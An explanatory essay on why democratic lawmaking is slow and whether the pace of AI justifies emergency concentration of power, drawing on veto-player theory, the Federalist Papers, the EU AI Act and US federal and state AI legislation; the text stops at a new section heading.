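# Why democratic institutions move slowly, and whether the pace of AI justifies emergency concentration of power

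## What makes democratic decisions slow and what the delay protects

Democracies divide the power to make binding rules among several institutions. A legislature passes statutes, an executive signs and enforces them, agencies work out the details, and courts can strike down the result. Each step takes time, and a contested law can take years. People complained about this long before computers, but artificial intelligence has sharpened the complaint. *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, van Kersbergen's research proposal on how democracies cope with rapid change, cites ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

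Some people conclude that presidents, ministers or small technical bodies should be able to make decisions about AI alone, at least for a time. This would concentrate power, because such decisions normally need several institutions. Whether this is wise depends a good deal on what the delay does, since some of it prevents mistakes and some of it is waste.

### Where the time goes

In the United States a bill starts in a committee, whose members call witnesses, take evidence and rewrite the text. Most bills go no further. The rest must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical wording. In the Senate, a minority can usually hold up a vote until 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it by returning it with objections. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two thirds of each chamber vote for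 it again.

Congress usually leaves the details of technical statutes to an agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency must normally publish a draft rule, invite written comments from anyone, consider them, and then publish the final rule with reasons. The comment period often lasts only 30 to 60 days. Agencies spend most of the time preparing the draft and answering objections, since a court may throw out a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The Act also lets an agency skip the comments for "good cause", which can include urgency.

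Courts can slow decisions through judicial review, their power to examine a law or government act and set it aside if it is unlawful. Review normally starts after the decision, when someone it harms goes to court, and appeals can take years. Review does not always delay a measure, because a judge can leave it in force while the case runs. A judge can also suspend it within days.

### Veto players

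Commenters can only delay a rule, but a Senate majority can stop a bill. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, bases his comparison of political systems on this power to block change. He defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The United States has three (the House, the Senate and the president), Greece has one (its parliament), and a coalition government has one for each party whose votes it needs.

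Tsebelis illustrates his argument with circles in two dimensions, but it can be followed on a line from 0, no regulation of some technology, to 10, a complete ban. Suppose current law is at 2, and each player prefers policies closer to their favourite point. A player whose favourite is 4 will accept anything between 2 and 6, and one whose favourite is 8 will accept anything above 2. If both must agree, the law can move to any point between 2 and 6. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that can replace the status quo its "winset".

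Giving a third player a veto can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it, because her consent is one more condition for a proposal to meet. If her favourite is 6, nothing changes, because she prefers everything between 2 and 6 to current law; in Tsebelis's terms, the other two "absorb" her. If her favourite is 3, she rejects everything above 4, and the winset shrinks to the policies between 2 and 4. If her favourite is 1, she wants less regulation than there is now, and no change can pass.

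According to Tsebelis, President Clinton's health care plan failed because the House, the Senate and the president stood on different sides of existing law, which left no room for an ambitious reform but some for the small changes that came later. In the European Union, each member government was also a veto player as long as decisions required unanimity. But the Single European Act, in force from 1987, introduced qualified majority voting, and by Tsebelis's account the governments then took up hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. They sped up by agreeing on a faster voting rule in advance, without declaring an emergency.

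A process with fewer vetoes is not always faster. In France, the right-wing majority under President Mitterrand tried to pass measures as ordinances, a form of government decree, but Mitterrand refused to sign them. The majority then passed the same measures through parliament, a slower process in which the president had no veto.

Veto player theory is about what institutions do with the preferences politicians already have, as Ganghof (2003) stresses; he calls its basic insight common sense. If a legislature has passed no AI law, counting its veto players will not show whether its members wanted one. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis says he is agnostic about whether slow change is good, because people who dislike the status quo will want a system that can change it quickly, and people who like it will not. He adds that quick change is valuable when an outside shock, such as the oil shock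 of the 1970s, upsets something that worked. Advocates of emergency powers over AI believe they are facing such a shock.

Deadlock can also shift power away from where the constitution put it, even when every veto stays in place. Tsebelis expects that where politicians cannot change the law, judges and bureaucrats will make policy themselves, and that in the extreme case a military regime may replace a presidential system that cannot solve its problems.

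### Haste and second thoughts in the Federalist Papers

The Americans who gave their government three veto players knew it would be slow. Their best-known defence of it is the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in New York in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed constitution.

*The Federalist 62* (1788), generally attributed to Madison, gives several reasons for having a Senate. Two dissimilar bodies are harder to corrupt than one. A single large assembly tends to yield to "sudden and violent passions" and to follow factious leaders. Its members, mostly private men serving short terms, also know too little about legislation. Madison blames the blunders of the American governments on "the heads rather than the hearts" of the people who made them, and he calls the laws that repeal and amend earlier laws "so many monuments of deficient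 wisdom."

He also values stability for its own sake. He argues that constant change in the law rewards the few who have the money and shrewdness to follow it, and that no prudent merchant will enter a new branch of commerce if his plans may become unlawful before he can carry them out. Tsebelis cites modern evidence that supports the point about merchants. Witold Henisz found higher growth and investment where the political system cannot change the economic rules, although countries with many veto players probably differ in other ways too. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* summarizes the usual view among political scientists, which is that more veto players make a government better at keeping to a policy and worse at adapting it.

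In the next essay, *The Federalist 63* (1788), Madison considers the danger that comes from the voters. He writes that the people, moved by passion or misled by interested men, may call for measures that they will later be "the most ready to lament and condemn". A senate can delay those measures until the people have thought again. Athens had no such safeguard, and it sentenced citizens to drink hemlock one day and voted them statues the next. Madison expects the public's considered judgement to prevail in the end, and the Senate's task is only to give it time. He adds that passions spread less readily in a large country, but a false belief that has taken hold there may last longer.

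In *The Federalist 73*, Hamilton (1788) defends the president's veto, mainly as a way for the president to protect his office against Congress, and secondarily as a way to prevent bad laws passed "through haste, inadvertence, or design". He argues that the danger of error shrinks as a measure is examined more often and by people in more varied situations, because a bad motive is unlikely to affect all parts of the government at the same moment. If three institutions each let a bad measure through three times in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will pass it fewer than three times in a hundred. If the same panic affects all three, the figure stays at thirty in a hundred, and the extra examinations achieve nothing. A shared panic is most likely in an emergency, so more examiners are then little help, and protection depends mostly on Madison's remedy of letting time pass.

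Madison grants that the check may sometimes be "injurious as well as beneficial". Hamilton expects it to defeat "a few good laws" but thinks preventing bad ones is ample compensation. He argues that American legislatures make too many laws, and that anything that tends to "keep things in the same state" is more likely to do good than harm. This premise is the weak point when the argument is applied to AI. If the technology changes while the legislature deliberates, leaving the law alone does not keep things in the same state, and it carries risks too.

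Hamilton wanted speed in the executive but not in the legislature. In *The Federalist 70* (1788), he argues that one person best supplies the "energy" an executive needs, because decision, activity, secrecy and dispatch all diminish as the number in charge grows. He even cites Rome, which repeatedly took refuge in a dictator. In the legislature, however, he writes that "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". He wanted energy for administering the laws and fighting wars, and he left debate to the people who make the laws. His argument therefore does not support a president who writes the rules as well as enforcing them.

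Hamilton's second reason for a single executive was that the public can see whom to blame. Members of a council shift responsibility to one another until nobody can tell who made a bad decision. Hamilton also thought a council of six to a dozen was more dangerous than one person, because an "artful leader" could unite a group that small, while everyone watches a single executive. These objections apply to any small expert board that might take over AI decisions. Publishing how each member voted would partly answer them.

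### Delay that protects nothing

Delay is useful if people use the time to improve or challenge a proposal. Committees and commenters find errors in drafts. People whom a rule will hurt, and whom its drafters may never have met, get a chance to say so. The losers may also accept a law more readily if their representatives had a fair opportunity to defeat it. Hamilton remarks that "the opposition must be at an end" once the legislature has passed a resolution, but it is hard to expect that of people whom nobody has heard.

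Delay does not provide these protections when a bill waits because a minority has discovered that it can block it, or because nobody on the committee understands it. Hamilton recognized the first problem, writing that men often oppose a thing "merely because they have had no agency in planning ...". Madison was concerned with ignorance, and hoped that long terms would give senators the time and motive to study. The US Congress gave up a source of expertise in 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of specialists who had advised it on technical questions.

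More staff, better advisers or a fixed date for a vote can reduce pointless delay without changing any institution's powers. Bypassing the legislature also removes the useful delay. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in practice because the same procedure can produce either. A senator who holds up a bill may be stalling or may have found a real flaw, and a comment period protects nobody if the agency has no staff to read the comments.

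### Speed and the executive

The political theorist William Scheuerman thinks the old division of labour between a slow legislature and a quick executive has become a liability. *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (Scheuerman 2002) starts from what social theorists call acceleration: technology advances faster, occupations and ways of organising work change within a generation rather than between generations, and daily life speeds up. The paper is about how constitutions change, but its reasoning also applies to ordinary law. If the executive is the branch best equipped to act quickly, and quick action is especially valuable, power will tend to move to the executive.

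Franklin Roosevelt gave an early example of impatience with constitutional delay when he answered proposals to secure the New Deal by amendment: "We can no longer afford the luxury of twenty-year lags." Because a crisis calls for a fast response, an executive who wants more power gains by using one, and may gain by manufacturing one. Scheuerman does not see a faster legislature as an easy solution. A parliament that gives up slow deliberation loses the main reason for its privileged place, and the detailed laws it passes in a hurry soon go out of date.

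It is less clear how far the shift has gone. Scheuerman says that only systematic empirical research can show whether acceleration has enlarged executive power, and Van Kersbergen, about two decades later, still finds the writing on acceleration and democracy too theoretical and speculative. Executives also may not be as fast as the argument assumes. A modern executive consists of many competing offices and bears little resemblance to the one man Hamilton described, and Scheuerman notes that dictatorships are often slow. Legislators, meanwhile, no longer spend days on the road or wait weeks for a letter, so some of the slowness that people in 1788 took to be part of deliberation may have come from slow travel and mail.

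Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, objects to the idea that a fast society outruns a slow state. Speed alone does not determine what a government can control. Governments can regulate some fast-moving investment, but slow problems such as an ageing population and global warming have proved very hard to deal with. Politicians also help decide what counts as urgent. A mayor may announce immediate action in public and then consult at length behind the scenes, or appear calm and methodical while pushing through a quick decision. If Saward is right, the claim that there is no time to consult is partly a political move, and someone other than the person making it should check it.

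Saward himself proposes treating tempo as something democracies can design. He lists parliamentary committees that examine bills at a distance from economic pressure and the government of the day, formal pauses for public comment or further inquiry, pilot projects, and referendums in several stages. He only sketches these ideas and does not test whether governments designed this way handle rapid change any better. He is also mainly interested in slowing decisions down, but design can also speed them up, as the European governments showed when they changed their voting rule. A legislature that expects urgent AI decisions could agree beforehand on a short procedure for them.

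### Emergency powers and the value of waiting

Many legal systems already allow faster action through emergency powers. These are legal authority, usually held by the executive, to act without the ordinary approvals during a declared or claimed crisis. A state of emergency is the formal declaration that activates these powers. They are usually justified as temporary, but the theory of veto players suggests why emergency measures may last. A veto protects the status quo, and an emergency measure becomes the status quo once it is in force. If ending it takes a new law, any veto player who has come to like the measure can block its repeal.

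A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so the power's supporters, rather than its opponents, need everybody's agreement. Tsebelis notes in a footnote that the winset strictly belongs to the default outcome, meaning whatever happens if nobody agrees, and that this is usually the status quo. Under a sunset clause, the default is that the power ends.

A small calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a government is considering an emergency measure on AI that nobody can undo. With probability 0.7 the measure is right and brings a gain of 100. With probability 0.3 it is a mistake and brings a loss of 150. The units are arbitrary, and the loss has to include any damage to the institutions themselves. Acting now is worth, on average,

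0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.

That is better than never acting. But the government can also wait until it knows which case it is in, and then act only if the measure is right. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, minus the harm done by the delay, L, so it is better than acting now if L is below 45. The 45 is the option value of delay, the gain from keeping an irreversible choice open until more is known.

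Now suppose that the government can always undo a mistake, with a loss of 20. Acting now is worth 70 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, and waiting is better only if L is below 6. A government that waits for certainty before taking a measure so easily reversed is probably making an error.

Where the answer falls between these two extremes depends on the reversal probability, the chance that a measure adopted as temporary ends when it is no longer needed. If undoing works half the time (and a failed attempt adds no further loss), the average loss from a mistake is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 150 = 85. Acting now is then worth 70 − 0.3 × 85 = 44.5, and waiting is better if L is below 25.5. In general, with a reversal probability of r, the threshold is 45 − 39r. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about an emergency measure because only one of them trusts the government to give the power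 back.

The calculation optimistically assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If there is only an even chance of learning the answer, and the government otherwise acts knowing no more than before, every threshold falls by half, so 45 becomes 22.5. If nobody learns anything during the delay, as when a bill sits in a committee without staff, the threshold is zero and any harm from waiting is too much.

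The value of L for artificial intelligence isn't known, and the 100 and the 150 are no easier to measure. The record of AI lawmaking in Brussels and Washington, together with the government interventions of 2026, gives some idea of how much harm waiting has done so far. There is a longer record for the reversal probability, from the Roman dictatorship to the COVID-19 pandemic.

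## How the European Union and the US Congress have legislated on AI

The European Union has a general law on AI but has postponed one of its largest parts. The United States has no such law, although members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). These delays had different causes, and some did more good than others, although both cases can be cited as evidence that legislatures are too slow for AI.

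### The AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each adopt a position on the draft and then negotiate a common text, which both must approve. The Council could approve the AI Act by qualified majority, so no single government had a veto.

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and require testing, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots with many uses, from writing poems to writing computer programs, did not fit this scheme well, and the proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

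Parliament and the governments spent the next 19 months working on their positions. Members of Parliament proposed several thousand amendments. They also took until December 2021 to decide which committees would lead the work, and that delay did not improve the law.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council adopted its position six days later and left the Commission to decide later how the rules would apply to general-purpose systems. Parliament's position, in June 2023, included duties for the developers of the large models behind chatbots. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023, after a final round of talks that spanned three days.

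Under the compromise, developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the Commission can change without a new law. Lawyers and translators then finished the text, both institutions voted, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties were to begin in stages over the following three years.

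| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree | 32 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans begin to apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties; most high-risk rules were due to begin | 63 |
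| 2 December 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk systems built into products | 87 |

### What the slow process caught and missed

If the EU had passed the Commission's draft within 18 months, it would have had a new AI law in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, with no specific rules for the general-purpose models that soon dominated the subject. It would then have had to reopen the law. Because the process was slower, legislators were still negotiating the text when these models became important, and they could add rules for them. This was luck, since nobody had delayed the bill in anticipation of them, but chances like this to respond to unexpected developments make waiting valuable.

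The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the European Commission could enforce them only after 44 months. Developers released several generations of models in the meantime.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty with two ideas from the study of technology policy. The "pacing problem" is that laws take years to enact and struggle to keep up with innovation. The Collingridge dilemma is that regulators cannot easily foresee a technology's risks until many people use it, and by then it is hard to control. Legislating faster helps with the pacing problem but makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, because legislators have less information when they decide.

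Ojanen and colleagues questioned 29 experts about European AI policy in two rounds in mid-2024, shortly before the Act entered into force. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI regulation lasts will depend more on how authorities apply and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. The panel was small, with only two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second, and it was judging a law that nobody had yet applied. But if the panel was right, the years after December 2023 deserve at least as much attention as the 32 months of drafting and negotiation before it.

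The long process also missed things, and the EU amended the Act in 2026 to prohibit two more practices. CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules* connects the additions with child protection and with the use of generative AI, such as Elon Musk's Grok, to make explicit deepfakes of children and celebrities. Such image generators were already widely used when the negotiators met in 2023. Being able to amend the law quickly helped, but more time in 2023 might not have, because lawmakers seem to have been responding to a scandal that had not happened by then.

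### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The same amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules. It is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus is a bill that changes several laws at once). The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, which calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

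The whole procedure took just over eight months, about a fifth of the time the Act itself had taken. Marilena Raouna, who spoke for Cyprus's presidency of the Council, called the May deal to delay the rules evidence of the institutions' "ability to act swiftly". They moved quickly because they faced a deadline. If Parliament and the Council had failed to agree, most of the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment entered into force. Few people in either institution wanted that outcome, so each had a strong reason to compromise. When the Act itself was under negotiation, failure to agree would only have left things as they were.

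The postponement is limited. Stand-alone high-risk systems have 16 more months to comply, until 2 December 2027. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery have 12 more months, until 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the bans and the duties for general-purpose models continue to apply, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the Commission's AI Office was still due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. The most capable models, which are the main concern of people who want emergency powers over AI, are therefore under rules that the EU did not postpone.

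The official reason for the delay, which the Council of the EU gives in the amendment's recitals, was that technical standards were late. The Act describes in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, and the standards are supposed to turn this into tests and procedures that a company can follow. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. These are specialist organisations in which experts, many of them from industry, work by consensus, and the missed deadline shows that moving a decision from politicians to technical experts does not necessarily speed it up.

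CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* notes that the Commission also presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut compliance costs and make Europe friendlier to innovation. Ojanen and colleagues call such measures deregulatory and link them to geopolitical competition. The missing standards and the push for deregulation probably both mattered. But if the missing standards had been only a pretext, the EU would probably have weakened other parts of the Act too, and according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment rolled back nothing that was already in force.

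The postponement is therefore better evidence that the EU adopted the high-risk rules before it could apply them than that it adopted them too slowly. A faster legislature would have finished the Act sooner and then waited longer for the standards, unless the standards bodies had also started earlier. The slow part was preparing the standards, which would still have had to be written under emergency powers.

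The Commission first proposed tying the start of the rules to that preparation. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidelines were available, or 12 months after for AI in products, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the Council kept those dates but dropped the condition. This gives companies certainty, and nobody can gain more time just by working slowly on a standard. However, unless the EU postpones the rules again, they will start on those dates even if the standards are ready earlier or still unfinished.

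The sixteen-month delay to the high-risk rules also does some harm. If faulty software rejects someone for a job or a loan in 2027, that person will lack protections the EU promised for 2026. Nobody has measured how many people this will affect.

### The ten-year moratorium

Congress has passed narrow AI laws but no comprehensive AI statute. One of the narrow laws, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. State legislatures have filled some of the gap, and in 2025 congressional Republicans tried to stop them.

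In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. Supporters argued that different rules in each state would burden AI companies and help China win the technological race. The bill included hardly any federal rules to replace the state laws. Because it was a budget bill, it did not need the usual 60 votes in the Senate. The House passed it 215 to 214 on 22 May. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known it contained the ban.

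While the Senate considered the bill over the following weeks, seventeen Republican governors wrote a letter opposing the moratorium (Sanders and Schneier 2025, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly accepted a five-year version and then turned against it, arguing that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

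Supporters of slow lawmaking hold that debate stops measures that are hard to undo, and it seems to have done so here. Had the moratorium become law, ending it early would normally have required the consent of the House, the Senate and the president. ChatGPT was then less than three years old, so a ten-year moratorium was close to permanent. The forty days between the House and Senate votes gave governors, and some members of Congress, time to find out what the bill contained. Madison wanted a senate for much the same situation, except that here the haste came from party leaders rather than an excited public.

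The margin overstates the Senate's opposition to the moratorium, however. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort for it, voted to strike it once he had clearly lost. Two days earlier, he and Blackburn had been close to a compromise, and a five-year ban might have passed. The moratorium would also have taken power from governors and state legislators, who are well organized and know how to reach a senator. Debate may be a poorer safeguard when the people a measure harms are scattered or do not know that it affects them.

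In November 2025, Republican lawmakers again looked for a way to block enforcement of state AI laws, and one option was to add the block to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They dropped the plan after another bipartisan protest. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to the news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

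President Trump then acted without Congress, by issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. He also told the commerce secretary to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with burdensome AI laws.

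The order was quicker than legislation but did less. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges. Klapper and colleagues expected states to contest the order on constitutional grounds. Eight days after Trump signed it, New York enacted a law on advanced AI. The order is easier to undo than the moratorium would have been, because the next president can revoke it without Congress. Any binding promises states have made in return for grants may be harder to reverse.

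Letting states regulate AI seems to have done little of the harm that the moratorium's supporters predicted so far. California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic still announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit security flaws, in April. The argument against a patchwork of state laws was mainly about what fifty different laws might do later, and Congress had time to see whether that harm occurred.

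### California, New York and Illinois

While Congress argued about whether states should regulate AI, three states enacted laws on frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and New York adopted the RAISE Act on 19 December, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois enacted a law in 2026. All three require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits.

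Divided power made this possible. A federal law needs the agreement of all three veto players, but a state can act without any other state's permission. Suppose that three institutions must all agree, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of doing so in a given year. If the chances are independent, a law passes about once in a thousand years. If ten states can each act alone with the same one-in-ten chance, the probability that at least one passes a law within the year is about 65 percent. These numbers are invented, and real legislatures copy one another, but it is still true that adding a body that can act alone can speed up a decision, while adding a veto player never can.

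California also moved cautiously. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, because he considered it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a paper from CCIA, a technology industry group. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes another objection, that nobody could update the bill's computing-power threshold to include other measures. The threshold might eventually have covered routine models and missed dangerous ones that were smaller and more efficiently trained.

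Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, relied more on transparency and less on legal liability than SB 1047 had. The delay gave California time to get expert advice and write a bill that the governor would sign, though some supporters of SB 1047 would say that it also led to a weaker law.

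New York Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to approve the RAISE Act only if it was changed. The amended act has largely the same scope and core requirements as California's SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. This weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier models. Sanders and Schneier add that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have long coped with local rules. In their view, the states' advantage is "speed and locality".

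Speed has drawbacks in the states too. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024, almost at the same time as the EU, postponed it the following year, and has since replaced it with lighter requirements. State governments also have limited means to enforce technical rules. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general safety framework, and California has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects these auditors to compete to give companies the least trouble, because the state lacks the capacity to set and police detailed standards.

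The states have been quick to pass AI laws that mostly require disclosure. Fifty state governments are much less likely to be able to handle a model that threatens national security, and only a few have tried to regulate frontier models. Still, their laws have been useful to Congress, which could see what a working statute looks like before writing its own.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to end the deadlock with a trade. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) offered Democrats federal oversight of frontier models and Republicans a limit on state laws. They released it for comment as a discussion draft in June 2026, and nobody has yet introduced it as a bill.

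The draft defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Private auditors would check the largest developers, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors and write detailed rules. According to Bullock, parts of the transparency section come almost word for word from SB 53.

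In exchange, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Both this limit and the audits would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. The shared deadline is clever because in 2029, companies that want to keep the limit on state laws and safety advocates who want to keep the audits would both need a new vote, and each would have something to offer the other. The ten-year moratorium included no comparable bargain.

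Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. His main objection is to the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing statute that overrides state law. Courts might consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. The Supreme Court did this when it reviewed California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the court held that the sales ban in effect regulated them. By the same reasoning, a rule about how chatbots treat children might count as a rule about development if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. The draft would also block future state laws that new dangers may make necessary.

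Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported within days that other critics thought the draft's safety provisions were too weak. On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, the bill would override only state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and would leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. That is close to the narrow version Bullock had said most of the draft's opponents in the AI safety community could accept. If Congress had passed the June draft as an emergency measure, it would have enacted the broad version.

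This supports the view that slow procedure protects the public from premature rules. Bullock's article also argues against slowness, and that argument has become stronger in 2026. He argues that without a statute, the executive and the security agencies improvise a series of decisions, with doubtful legal authority and no set procedure for the companies involved. His example is the Commerce Department's use of export controls against an Anthropic model in June, which fits Tsebelis's warning about deadlock. A federal agency also needs years to hire experts and learn how to regulate, so a law passed after a disaster may come too late to help much.

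The harm from waiting therefore depends on the proposal. Waiting did little harm when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it does more when the proposal would create federal oversight that everybody may suddenly need, especially since Congress could limit a mistake with a sunset clause.

Pressure on Congress grew in the autumn. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that by September some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found more willingness to regulate but perhaps no quick path to a law. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and by early December Congress had passed neither it nor any other comprehensive AI law.

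Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but a Republican president will still hold the veto. The sponsors can reintroduce the FRONTIER Act on the first day of the new Congress. They already have support from both parties, so the hardest part will probably be getting the new majority and the president to agree on which state laws to displace.

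## The argument for concentrating AI decisions and the nuclear precedent

Delays like these have led some people to conclude that someone other than the legislature should decide. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The capabilities of AI change greatly within months.
2. Some of the harm they could do, or the shifts of power they could cause, would be irreversible.
3. Legislatures cannot act before that happens.
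4. A president or a small technical body can act in time, and would decide well enough.
5. Whoever receives the power will give it up when the danger has passed.

The argument needs all five premises. Fast change, irreversible harm and slow legislatures make waiting more harmful, which raises L in the option-value calculation. But they do not justify letting one office act alone if it is likely to choose badly or to keep the power. The best-known writers on the subject discuss speed and irreversibility at length but say much less about how the power would be returned.

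### Dangers that leave no time to prepare

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his main example, he imagines that an atomic bomb can be made with only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists might keep the method secret for a while, but eventually somebody would publish or rediscover it, and a few of the millions of people then able to destroy a city would want to.

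Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no institution can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

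Bostrom's remedies are much stronger policing and global governance. In the most extreme form of policing he describes, everyone wears a camera and microphone, and software watches the recordings for signs of an attack. He argues that governments could not wait for a clear threat before building this system, because the warning might be "as short as hours or days". They would have to build it early and keep it on standby, and he admits that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism".

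He does not recommend it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, says he has left out almost all the downsides of his remedies, and does not judge the overall balance. He also suggests designing the surveillance system so that it operates only with permission from several independent parties, which would keep some vetoes even here. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

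If the warning comes only hours before the danger, a president is not much better placed than a legislature. Inspectors and monitoring systems help only if they are already in place, since nobody can train inspectors or set up a monitoring system in a day. A legislature has time to create them, with conditions attached, before the danger appears. So Bostrom's point about timing is a better argument for early legislation than for emergency rule.

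### A century of change in ten years

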